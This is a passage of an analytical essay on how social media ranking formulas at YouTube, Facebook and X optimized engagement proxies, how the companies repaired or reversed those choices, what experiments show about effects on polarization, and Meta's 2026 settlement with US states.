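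The demotion also tests Wentworth's claim that repairs create new problems elsewhere. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, tracked how often people shared YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. Sharing of conspiracy videos declined on both sites, so the repair had benefits beyond YouTube. On Reddit, however, people began sharing more videos from channels that specialize in conspiracy theories, including videos less blatant than the ones YouTube had demoted. The researchers worry that the repair pushed people towards this milder material. But sharing of mainstream news videos, their control group, jumped on Reddit at the same time, so some of the increase may not have come from the repair.

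It is hard to tell whether the improvement lasted after early 2020. In 2021 Goodrow repeated the 70% figure and added that consumption of borderline content from recommendations was "significantly below 1%". But in 2019 the company had already said that borderline content, however viewers reached it, made up a fraction of 1% of viewing in the United States, so the 2021 statement is compatible with further progress, no change, or some backsliding.

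### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed's goal would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research showing that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of the disclosed documents, found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

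Facebook's new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text was worth 30. These points did not depend on what a comment said, but Facebook adjusted them according to how close the people involved were.

By the company's own measures, the change worked. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

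People soon warned that the change was harming public debate. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A team of Facebook data scientists took up his complaint in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

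These complaints are imperfect evidence. BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and had an interest in blaming the formula, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. How much harm the formula did is much disputed, but Facebook's employees did take the first step of correction by noticing a likely problem within months of the change and naming a likely cause.

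Facebook was slower to fix the problem. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", which are reshared posts whose original author is neither a friend of the viewer nor someone the viewer follows. His colleagues later focused on a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were predicted to share it or comment on it. In the spring of 2020 Facebook removed this term for civic and health posts, after early tests found that this reduced the spread of false content. In August 2021 it announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it eventually gave such predictions no weight in ranking civic posts. About a year and a half passed between the first warnings and the first change to the term,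 and another year or more before the company applied the same principle more widely.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan suspects that one of the fixes also created a new problem. He explains that Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight of a comment high. Comments then counted for far more than anything else, and posts that start arguments reliably attract them. He has no measurements to prove that the change backfired, and documents from after mid-2020 are scarce.

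### The weight of an angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button, for love, laughter, surprise, sadness and anger. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the disclosed documents to trace how the company changed the weight of the anger reaction.

| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, where a like is 1 | What happened |
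|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Employees suspected early on that favouring controversial posts would invite spam, abuse and clickbait |
| 2018 | 4 | Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions equally |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and managers turned down proposals to lower the weight |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Further research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts |
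| September 2020 | 0 | Facebook raised "love" and "sad" to 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the newspaper's headline because Facebook gave five points to all the new reactions, not just anger. The objection is fair, and it makes the case a cleaner example of proxy failure. The company chose reactions because they show stronger feeling than a like, which an angry reaction does.

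When the weight on angry reactions went to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, according to Facebook's data scientists. Users' activity on Facebook did not change, probably because angry reactions were a small part of all engagement. A 2020 document counted 429 million of them a week, against 63 billion likes and 11 billion loves. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2.1 billion points a week, compared with 63 billion from likes and 55 billion from loves. (The feed uses predictions for each user, not weekly totals, so this is only a rough guide.) But angry reactions were a large part of the engagement on bad posts, so Facebook could reduce the spread of those posts with little effect on overall activity.

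An optimist can conclude that some repairs are nearly free, and that persistent employees with good data eventually got this one made. But the repair still came more than a year after the company's own scientists had confirmed the problem. Since it cost the company nothing, lost revenue cannot fully explain the delay. One employee wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, because managers did not want to treat different emotions differently. They preferred a formula that looked neutral, though it had never given a like and an angry face equal weight.

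Facebook made the repair voluntarily and could have undone it at any time. The response lag, as defined earlier, ends only when a remedy binds the company, so it did not end in September 2020.

### The measure that decides which repairs go ahead

"Objective" can refer to several things inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the goals of the whole company, the goals a team pursues over six to twelve months, the metrics used to decide whether to launch a feature after a one- or two-week test, and the weights in the ranking formula. A company can change the weights without changing the rest.

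In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led Facebook's team working on false and divisive content, briefed Zuckerberg on a plan to remove the boost for chains of reshares more widely. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the metric whose side effects the change was meant to repair, so Facebook would launch the repair only if it left the faulty proxy more or less undamaged.

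Another proposal would have limited the reach of Facebook's most active users. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by Media Matters, an executive objected that the limit would be unfair to girls who became very active to promote their cookies. Zuckerberg approved the limit but cut its weighting by 80% and asked staff not to bring him something like that again.

Sorting the repairs by their effect on usage shows how much this filter mattered.

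| Change | Effect on use of the platform | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time | Fewer views, more time spent watching | Adopted it in full |
| YouTube demotes tabloid videos | Slightly less watch time after three weeks, more after three months | Kept it |
| Facebook sets anger to zero | None | Kept it, as of October 2021 |
| Facebook demotes posts that users call "bad for the world" | People opened the app less often | Deployed a weaker version |
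| Facebook drops the boost for reshare chains on all topics | Zuckerberg feared a loss of MSI | Did it only for civic and health posts and in a few countries |

The companies adopted the changes that didn't hurt their business and weakened or restricted those that did or might, as the pessimistic reading predicts about repair efforts. Five cases are a small sample, though, and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos complicates the pattern, since a company that looked only at the first three weeks of results would have rejected it.

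### Fewer notifications

That demotion raises the possibility that many repairs seem to hurt usage only because companies measure them too soon. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes the best-known example, the Facebook notification test mentioned earlier. Facebook's data scientists suspected that the company didn't have to choose between satisfied users and active ones, so they sent one group only a few notifications for a year. Usage gradually recovered, and by the end of the year that group was using Facebook more than the others and was also more satisfied.

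Instagram later achieved a similar result without the early loss. It had been sending notifications that people were likely to click on. Its engineers built a model to select the ones that made a real difference to whether someone used the app, and Meta (2022) reports that this cut the number of notifications substantially with no decline in engagement.

Facebook also ran the experiment in reverse. For a random group of users, called the "minimal integrity holdout", it removed some of the terms that lower the scores of poor-quality posts. The terms against clickbait and pages that exist to show advertisements made the most difference. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects such results from a workshop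 of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

The experts estimated that a social media ranking change takes around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds along a simple exponential curve, a one-week test would measure about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, so a company could easily see an immediate loss and miss a gradual benefit.

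This gives optimists only limited support, because the same experts thought complete reversals were rare. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft found no test in which a clear gain had turned into a clear loss, or the reverse. The experts did name changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, and correction usually involves such changes. Companies may therefore be underestimating how much correction would benefit them, but only some corrections would do so.

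Long tests are also rare. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Sigerson and colleagues could establish only that at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer. Even a long test of activity misses harms that don't change how much people use the app.

### Repairs that the companies undid

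Around the 2020 US election, Facebook used a set of emergency measures known internally as "Break the Glass". One of them concerned live video, which the company had weighted at up to 600 times the normal level to encourage people to adopt it. This had helped several poor-quality videos spread extremely fast. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook had undone safety measures before the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and rushed to restore them immediately afterwards, including a cap of 60 on the weight of live video.

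Facebook clearly knew how to reduce the spread of such material and could do so within days, but it treated the measures as something for emergencies and restored the cap only after the damage was done. One temporary measure did outlast the crisis. After the riot, Facebook cancelled its plan to start recommending civic and health Groups again (Horwitz, 2023).

The reduction of political content lasted longer but also ended. Facebook began testing it in 2021, partly because users had said in surveys that they wanted less politics. In January 2025 the company, now called Meta, began bringing political content back into people's feeds. No law had required the reduction, so the company could end it on its own.

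Whether the reversal undid a useful fix depends on what the fix was for. Demoting all political posts suppresses useful ones along with misleading ones, and a person who follows a campaign may reasonably want to hear from it. The case against the reversal is stronger for the narrower change of 2020 and 2021, when Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank civic posts. People could still see political posts, but Facebook no longer promoted them for being likely to provoke a reaction.

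Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, its ranked timeline did some filtering. In a long-running experiment, users with a chronological timeline saw posts that Twitter rated "marginally abusive" about 8% more often than users with the ranked one. After the sale, the company published its ranking formula but withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the earlier filtering is left.

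A fix can also fail while it is still in place. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores in the News Feed had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached as much as a billion. Facebook demoted bad posts by cutting their scores in half. That was enough to bury an ordinary post, but it left a post with a billion points at 500 million, still far above ordinary posts. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Facebook could have truthfully said that it demoted such posts, even though the demotions did little to those with the highest scores.

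### What the platforms say they optimize in 2026

The large platforms now say their feeds use a mixture of signals, as X does in its published formula and Meta does in its accounts of Facebook's surveys. YouTube still cites the 70% fall of 2019 in an undated explainer, which also tells viewers that they can shape their recommendations by answering surveys. Using a mixture of signals is progress from YouTube's reliance on clicks before 2012, and it came mostly without legal pressure.

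The measure companies use to judge changes to the formula has changed less. Participants in the 2026 workshop agreed unanimously that platforms put long-term business outcomes first. The standard problem in Sigerson and colleagues' paper is to predict how many people will use a service each day six months later, based on seven days of clicks, likes, comments, reshares and return visits. The participants also acknowledged that launch decisions depend on costs and benefits that such numbers leave out, so concern about harm could still influence those decisions. They found that elaborate combinations of signals seldom predict much better than the simplest method, which is to look at how the company's preferred long-term measure moved during the test.

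## How sure is it that the feeds caused harm, and why is it still disputed?

A platform may change its feed because the feed did damage, or only because enough people were angry about it. Optimists and pessimists both assume that the feeds did damage. If they did little, we can learn much less from their history about how harm gets corrected than either side believes.

### Rohin Shah's objections

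In 2021 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah went through the most widely read arguments for worrying about recommender systems and found them unconvincing. He thought nobody knew whether the feeds were harmful, and that the critics were far too confident.

Part of his complaint was that critics blamed recommender systems for things that also happen without them. He described a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of social media. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp, a messaging service, has no advertisements or recommender system but has had bad outcomes too, so perhaps neither was the problem. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and said it was causing lynchings, as though this supported his case. Ranking could still make such harms worse, but finding out requires comparing outcomes with and without it.

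Harris also argued that the companies' changes proved the critics right. Shah thought the changes could be explained just as well by pressure from the critics and the public they had rallied. The companies would have given in to that pressure whether or not the problem was serious, and whether or not the changes did any good.

This objection applies to some repairs more than others. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists measured a drop in misinformation, so the company had evidence that the change helped. The case for fixing echo chambers is weaker. Wentworth listed them among the harms that outsiders noticed and pressed companies to fix, but according to the 2023 review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, online echo chambers may matter less than people have assumed and are smaller than offline ones. Companies may have yielded to pressure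 over a problem that was mostly offline.

Shah also warned that a well-meant change could make things worse. News almost always divides people, so a feed that promotes whatever bridges political divides might stop recommending news and leave its users ignorant. Shah's examples were hypothetical, but the 2020 election experiments, described below, later provided a real one.

Shah's criticism led to at least one public retraction. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon had argued that making feeds serve their users' values was one of the best causes a charitable person could work on, mainly because it would help with aligning AGI. They described the feeds as extremely addictive and blamed them for harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Shah followed the four links they cited as evidence. Two led to news articles, to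 which he gives almost no weight. The third led to a paper about what users believe Facebook's algorithm does. The fourth led to a paper about phones and cognitive capacity, and email could explain its findings as easily as feeds could.

In a note added under the passage on 18 October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon conceded that the evidence for concrete harms is "quite weak and speculative" but said their main argument does not strongly depend on it. That is fair for their argument about AGI, but their estimate of the direct damage from badly aligned feeds does depend on a harm of some size. They estimated that people spend about 2.4 billion hours a day on such services, or 100 million person-years every year. If better feeds would make that time 1% better, the loss is a million quality-adjusted life years annually (each is a year of life in full health). They called 1% conservative but did not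 base it on any measurement, and they could imagine the total being a hundred times larger or smaller.

### The 2020 election experiments

Shah advised testing the claims with randomized trials and careful statistics, and researchers have since run several large trials. Most measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing political party. Researchers commonly ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and report changes in degrees or in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of the population past about 1% of other people, and a shift of 0.12 would move them past about 5%.

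During the 2020 US election, academic researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram in cooperation with Meta. In one, Andrew Guess of Princeton University and his colleagues moved a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users became less active, and on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, knowledge and offline behaviour did not detectably change. Reason (2023) reported that the team concluded its findings "rule out even modest effects".

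Two companion experiments had similar results. Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users, who then saw much less political news but became neither more nor less polarized, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users, who saw less uncivil language but did not change detectably on any of eight measures of their attitudes.

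Tom Cunningham, in the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, points out that the three experiments could have missed effects of up to about 0.03 standard deviations. The experiments changed one person's feed at a time, without changing the feeds of friends and family, and had run for about six weeks on average when participants answered the surveys. He guesses that the effect on a whole country over many years could be ten or twenty times larger than such experiments would measure, which would turn 0.03 into 0.3 to 0.6. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations over forty years, so an effect of that size would account for roughly a quarter to a half of the rise.

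That calculation multiplies the largest effect the experiments could have missed by twenty, but if the true effect was zero, the total is also zero. Cunningham himself doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. American polarization had been growing for about twenty years before social media existed, it grew fastest among people least likely to be online, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent trend.

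### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so an experiment with one may hide the effect of any particular kind of post. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) changed only the ranking of hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds without X's cooperation. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

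After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension spent seven days pushing hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and adding a few to others'. The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Those who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

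This is good evidence that what a feed contains can change how people feel about their opponents, but the effects are small and uncertain. The plausible range for the first effect is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know whether the change lasted. The effects on mood had already disappeared by that day.

Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show that ranking by engagement favours such posts. They did find that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Evidence from Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, helps to fill this gap. They asked Twitter users how each post made them feel about their own side and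 the other side. Posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking left users feeling warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from a chronological feed did. These were immediate reactions, and the paper leaves open whether they last.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X actually used. In the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, so some kept their usual feed and others had to switch.

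| After about seven weeks | Usually chronological, stayed | Usually chronological, switched to ranked | Usually ranked, stayed | Usually ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

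People who switched to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative opinions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions, while those who switched away from it did not change measurably. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization, which agrees with the 2020 experiments.

The researchers propose that the asymmetry arises because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. X's ranking showed people more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations, and new users of the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists it had shown them. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning off the ranking does not remove its influence. Posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of participants who had switched to the ranked feed than in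 those of people who had never switched.

If this is right, the 2020 experiments could not have found much, because they removed the ranking from the feeds of people it had already influenced. More generally, repairing a system would not undo its earlier effects.

The evidence for this persistence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again, so it is inferred from comparing two different groups. The result for switching on comes from 1,206 participants who had already chosen the chronological feed and were older, whiter and better educated than the rest. Reweighting the sample to match these traits did not remove the asymmetry between switching on and switching off, but people who reject the default feed may also differ in ways that no survey recorded. Most participants also self-reported whether they stuck to their assigned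 feed.

A shift towards conservative opinions is also not a harm in itself, and a conservative might welcome it. It matters for gradual loss of control because ranking software moved opinions on a war and on criminal investigations. Why the software had this effect is unclear. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the ranking promotes whatever is engaging, which happened to be conservative in that time and place. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on a platform owner's preferences. On Quattrociocchi's account, the shift is a side effect of optimizing a proxy, engagement, but if an owner wanted the shift, it would be ordinary propaganda using a new tool.

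### Six months of friendlier feeds

The longest of the recent trials also points to small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users for up to six months around the 2024 election. The trial had 9,386 participants, including a control group, and tested five alternative feeds. One promoted posts showing compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

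Taken together, the five feeds reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the feeds offset about two and a half years of growth, or 6% of the four-decade increase. The feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

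An effect of 0.027 is slightly below what the 2020 experiments could reliably detect, so the null results of 2020 and the positive result of 2026 are both consistent with a feed having a small effect on its user's hostility. Six months produced no larger change than seven days did in Piccardi's study, which is some evidence against the effect continuing to build with exposure. The comparison is rough because the feeds were different.

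Some doubt remains about the result. The researchers tested ten outcomes, and if the feeds had no effect, ten independent tests at their significance threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. But three outcomes passed the threshold, and all five feeds shifted polarization in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain everything. The true effect of such feeds may be larger than the study measured, because the extension could not change what people saw on their phones, where most use takes place.

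### Teenagers' mental health

The dispute over teenagers rests on different evidence. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied Facebook as it opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. Students' mental health got worse at colleges that had gained access, compared with colleges that were still waiting, which a national trend cannot easily explain. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Neither study settles whether ranked feeds are to blame. The first is about college students, and most of the rollout came before Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, so the harm it measured probably came from something other than ranking. The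 second combines many kinds of technology, and because it compares individuals, it would miss a harm that affected a whole school, including pupils who stayed offline. The experiments by Gauthier and Stray found no effect on well-being, but they were done with adults.

### Why the dispute has lasted

The dispute over whether feeds caused harm has lasted despite a great deal of research, because four features of the feeds make the results hard to interpret.

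**Nearly everyone is exposed to the feeds, so it is hard to find a clean comparison group.** A drug trial can compare people who have taken the drug with people who never have. People in a feed experiment have usually used the platform for years, so any effects it has already had are present in both the treatment and control groups. People who never signed up can still be affected indirectly. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that only about 21% of American adults use X, but they include journalists and politicians, who carry what happens there into newspapers and parliaments.

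**Effects may work through groups and over years.** Suppose a feed makes each user *d* degrees more hostile through the posts it shows her. Suppose it also makes everybody *s* degrees more hostile, because politicians and journalists learn that angry posts do well. As in the companies' A/B tests, the shared part reaches both groups. The control group is *d* + *s* degrees more hostile than it would be in a world without such feeds, and the treated group, which gets a harmless feed, is *s* degrees more hostile. The experiment measures the difference:

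(d + s) − s = d.

If the direct effect of the feed, *d*, is 1.5, an experiment's result is 1.5 whether the effect through content makers' incentives, *s*, is 0 or 15. Milli and colleagues raise this objection to the 2020 experiments, and Stray and colleagues suspect that those incentives matter more than the direct effect they measured. One hint that *s* is above zero is that a Polish party told Facebook it had made its posts more negative to suit the formula, but nobody has measured how large *s* is.

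The length of the experiment raises a similar problem. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough because, in the industry's experience, users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That is reasonable for people changing their habits in an app, but it may not hold for someone who grew up with the app.

**Platforms change while researchers study them.** According to Cunningham, Facebook had already sharply reduced the partisan content in its feeds before the 2020 experiments, and it had emergency measures in place around that election, so the experiments may have tested the feed at its mildest. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a company can alter its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Publication also takes time. Guess and colleagues finished their experiments in December 2020 and published them in July 2023. The trial of X's ranking ended in September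 2023 and was published in February 2026, and X says it has since overhauled its ranking. In both cases, critics and companies may have been arguing about a feed that no longer existed.

**The companies hold the data.** Piccardi and colleagues (2025) complain that platforms have "the sole power" to study the effects of their ranking. Companies were starting to let outside researchers in when Belli co-founded a team at Twitter in 2017 that worked on the ethics of machine learning. His *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) describes how outsiders have since lost much of that access. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how it targeted political advertisements. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle,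 which researchers had used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to restrict data about people who never agreed to be studied. But as Belli points out, access in the United States was voluntary, so companies could withdraw it for any reason. In Europe, the Digital Services Act has given researchers a legal right to data for studying risks to society. Researchers elsewhere have turned to browser extensions, which don't need a company's permission but are poor substitutes. They don't capture phone use and reach only people willing to install them, many of whom drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray's extension, 9,386 stayed long enough and answered enough questions to be included.

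Differences in what the researchers changed explain the disagreement between experiments at least as well as funding does. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) notes that Piccardi's results contradict earlier work that researchers did in collaboration with Meta and with its funding. But Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help and, like the Meta experiments, found no effect on affective polarization. Still, when a company decides which experiments can happen, people have a reason to distrust even a correct result.

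Researchers also disagree about what to count. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarized. Cunningham objects that much of the effect came from one question in a combined index, which asked how often people had seen news that helped them understand their own party or the other one. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. People who leave Facebook see less political news there, and whether that counts as being less polarized depends on how polarization is defined.

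### What if the harm is small?

The evidence so far suggests that feed ranking has a small direct effect on hostility and may have a somewhat larger one on political opinions. The size of its shared effects is unknown. The optimistic and pessimistic readings would be weakened in different ways, depending on how large those shared effects turn out to be.

If the harm is small, the optimist loses a success story, because fixing a minor problem under pressure doesn't show that a society can fix a major one. The optimist's first premise, that people can tell when a system pursues the wrong thing, is also weaker, since millions of people were sure that feeds were tearing their countries apart and would have been largely mistaken. People who raise false alarms about feeds may do the same about AI, and companies might then learn to ignore them. The optimist would still have some narrower cases,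 such as YouTube's clickbait.

If the feeds caused no serious harm, the pessimist's case is weakened more than the optimist's. Social media would no longer be an example of Byrnes's worry about slow agreement, and Facebook's slow repairs would matter less. The pessimist could still point to Facebook's conduct, since it weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts without knowing how much damage they caused. A company that does this over a small harm might do the same over a large one, but that would be a prediction, not something that happened with social media.

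### What if the harm is large but nobody can prove it?

In this case the optimist loses the second premise, that people can trace trouble to the system that causes it. The later steps fail too, since legislators and executives will hesitate to pay for a repair when nobody can show what needs repairing. The optimist can then only argue that societies can act before they have proof, as Facebook did when it changed its ranking of civic posts. But acting without proof also produces the changes Shah feared, which may do nothing or make matters worse without anyone being able to tell.

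The pessimist would be right but, as with Wentworth's unseen harms, unable to persuade a sceptic. If no experiment can detect a harm, no one can tell whether a repair has worked, because a measurement that could confirm the repair could probably have found the harm. Pessimists who want to use social media as a warning about AI therefore need evidence on the shared effects, for instance from countries or platforms that adopted ranking at different times, or from data that companies would have to share on what politicians and publishers began to post after a ranking formula changed.

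## What did courts and legislators do, and how long did it take?

Courts and legislators acted before researchers agreed about the harm. Since 2022, authorities in China, the European Union, Australia and the United States have imposed obligations on social media companies. Companies cannot drop these when their strategy changes, as Meta did with its own limits on political posts in 2025. The most detailed obligations come from a settlement that Meta reached with most American states in August 2026.

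### Meta's settlement with the American states

The states sued Meta in October 2023. They alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make young people use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data on children under 13. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and was expected to last through October, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Eight days later the two sides settled, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered their terms as a consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order. Meta admitted no liability.

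The table combines the California Attorney General's list in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) with the clause-by-clause account in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) from PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. The changes apply to users under 18 in 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

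| Change for users under 18 | Default or option |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined | Default, and only a parent can relax it |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages and settings | Default, and only a parent can relax it |
| No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours | Default |
| A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Default |
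| No counts of likes or reactions | Default, and only a parent can relax it |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Compulsory |
| A chronological feed of accounts the user follows | Option for the teenager or a parent |
| Autoplay switched off | Option for the teenager or a parent |

Meta must also check users' ages, search for accounts belonging to children under 13, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The chronological feed and the reminders came first, in December 2026, according to Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026). Most of the other changes are due by late February 2027, and the full system of age checks by August 2027. The daily limit and the night block last five years, and most other terms last ten.

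Meta and a committee of attorneys general jointly choose an independent auditor, who can inspect the company's data, systems and internal documents unless they are legally privileged. The auditor reports to the committee and publishes a summary, while the courts keep the power to enforce the terms (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). This oversight is much stronger than the voluntary repairs at Facebook, which outsiders learned about from leaked documents. But Meta gets 30 days to comment on each draft, and the first public summary will not appear until more than a year after the settlement. The auditor also checks whether Meta carries out the terms, which it could do without making teenagers any happier.

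The agreement's payment schedules add up to between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported $17 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, and Meta announced about $18 billion. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*, so the guaranteed annual instalments of roughly $1.17 billion equal a little over two days of revenue. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day. Four of the states had been preparing to ask for nearly $200 billion, so investors may have been relieved.

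### How many teenagers the limits will affect

Messages and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours. A teenager who has used up her two hours can still watch a 25-minute video, although Meta may not suggest it to her.

A teenager can also open another app. naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną* describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which a team led by Dimitri Christakis of Seattle Children's estimated how much this matters. The researchers used phone records from 1,803 young Android users, collected between 2020 and 2025. Facebook and Instagram accounted for about a fifth of the time these users spent on social media, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for the rest. The two-hour limit would affect 7.7% of teenagers if it applied only to Meta, and 63.1% if it applied to all five services. The night block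 would affect about 78% of teenagers who use Meta's apps, but it leaves out the hours from 10 p.m. to midnight, when teenagers are about as active as they are from midnight to 6 a.m. These estimates are projections from past behaviour. Christakis also serves as an expert witness in social media lawsuits.

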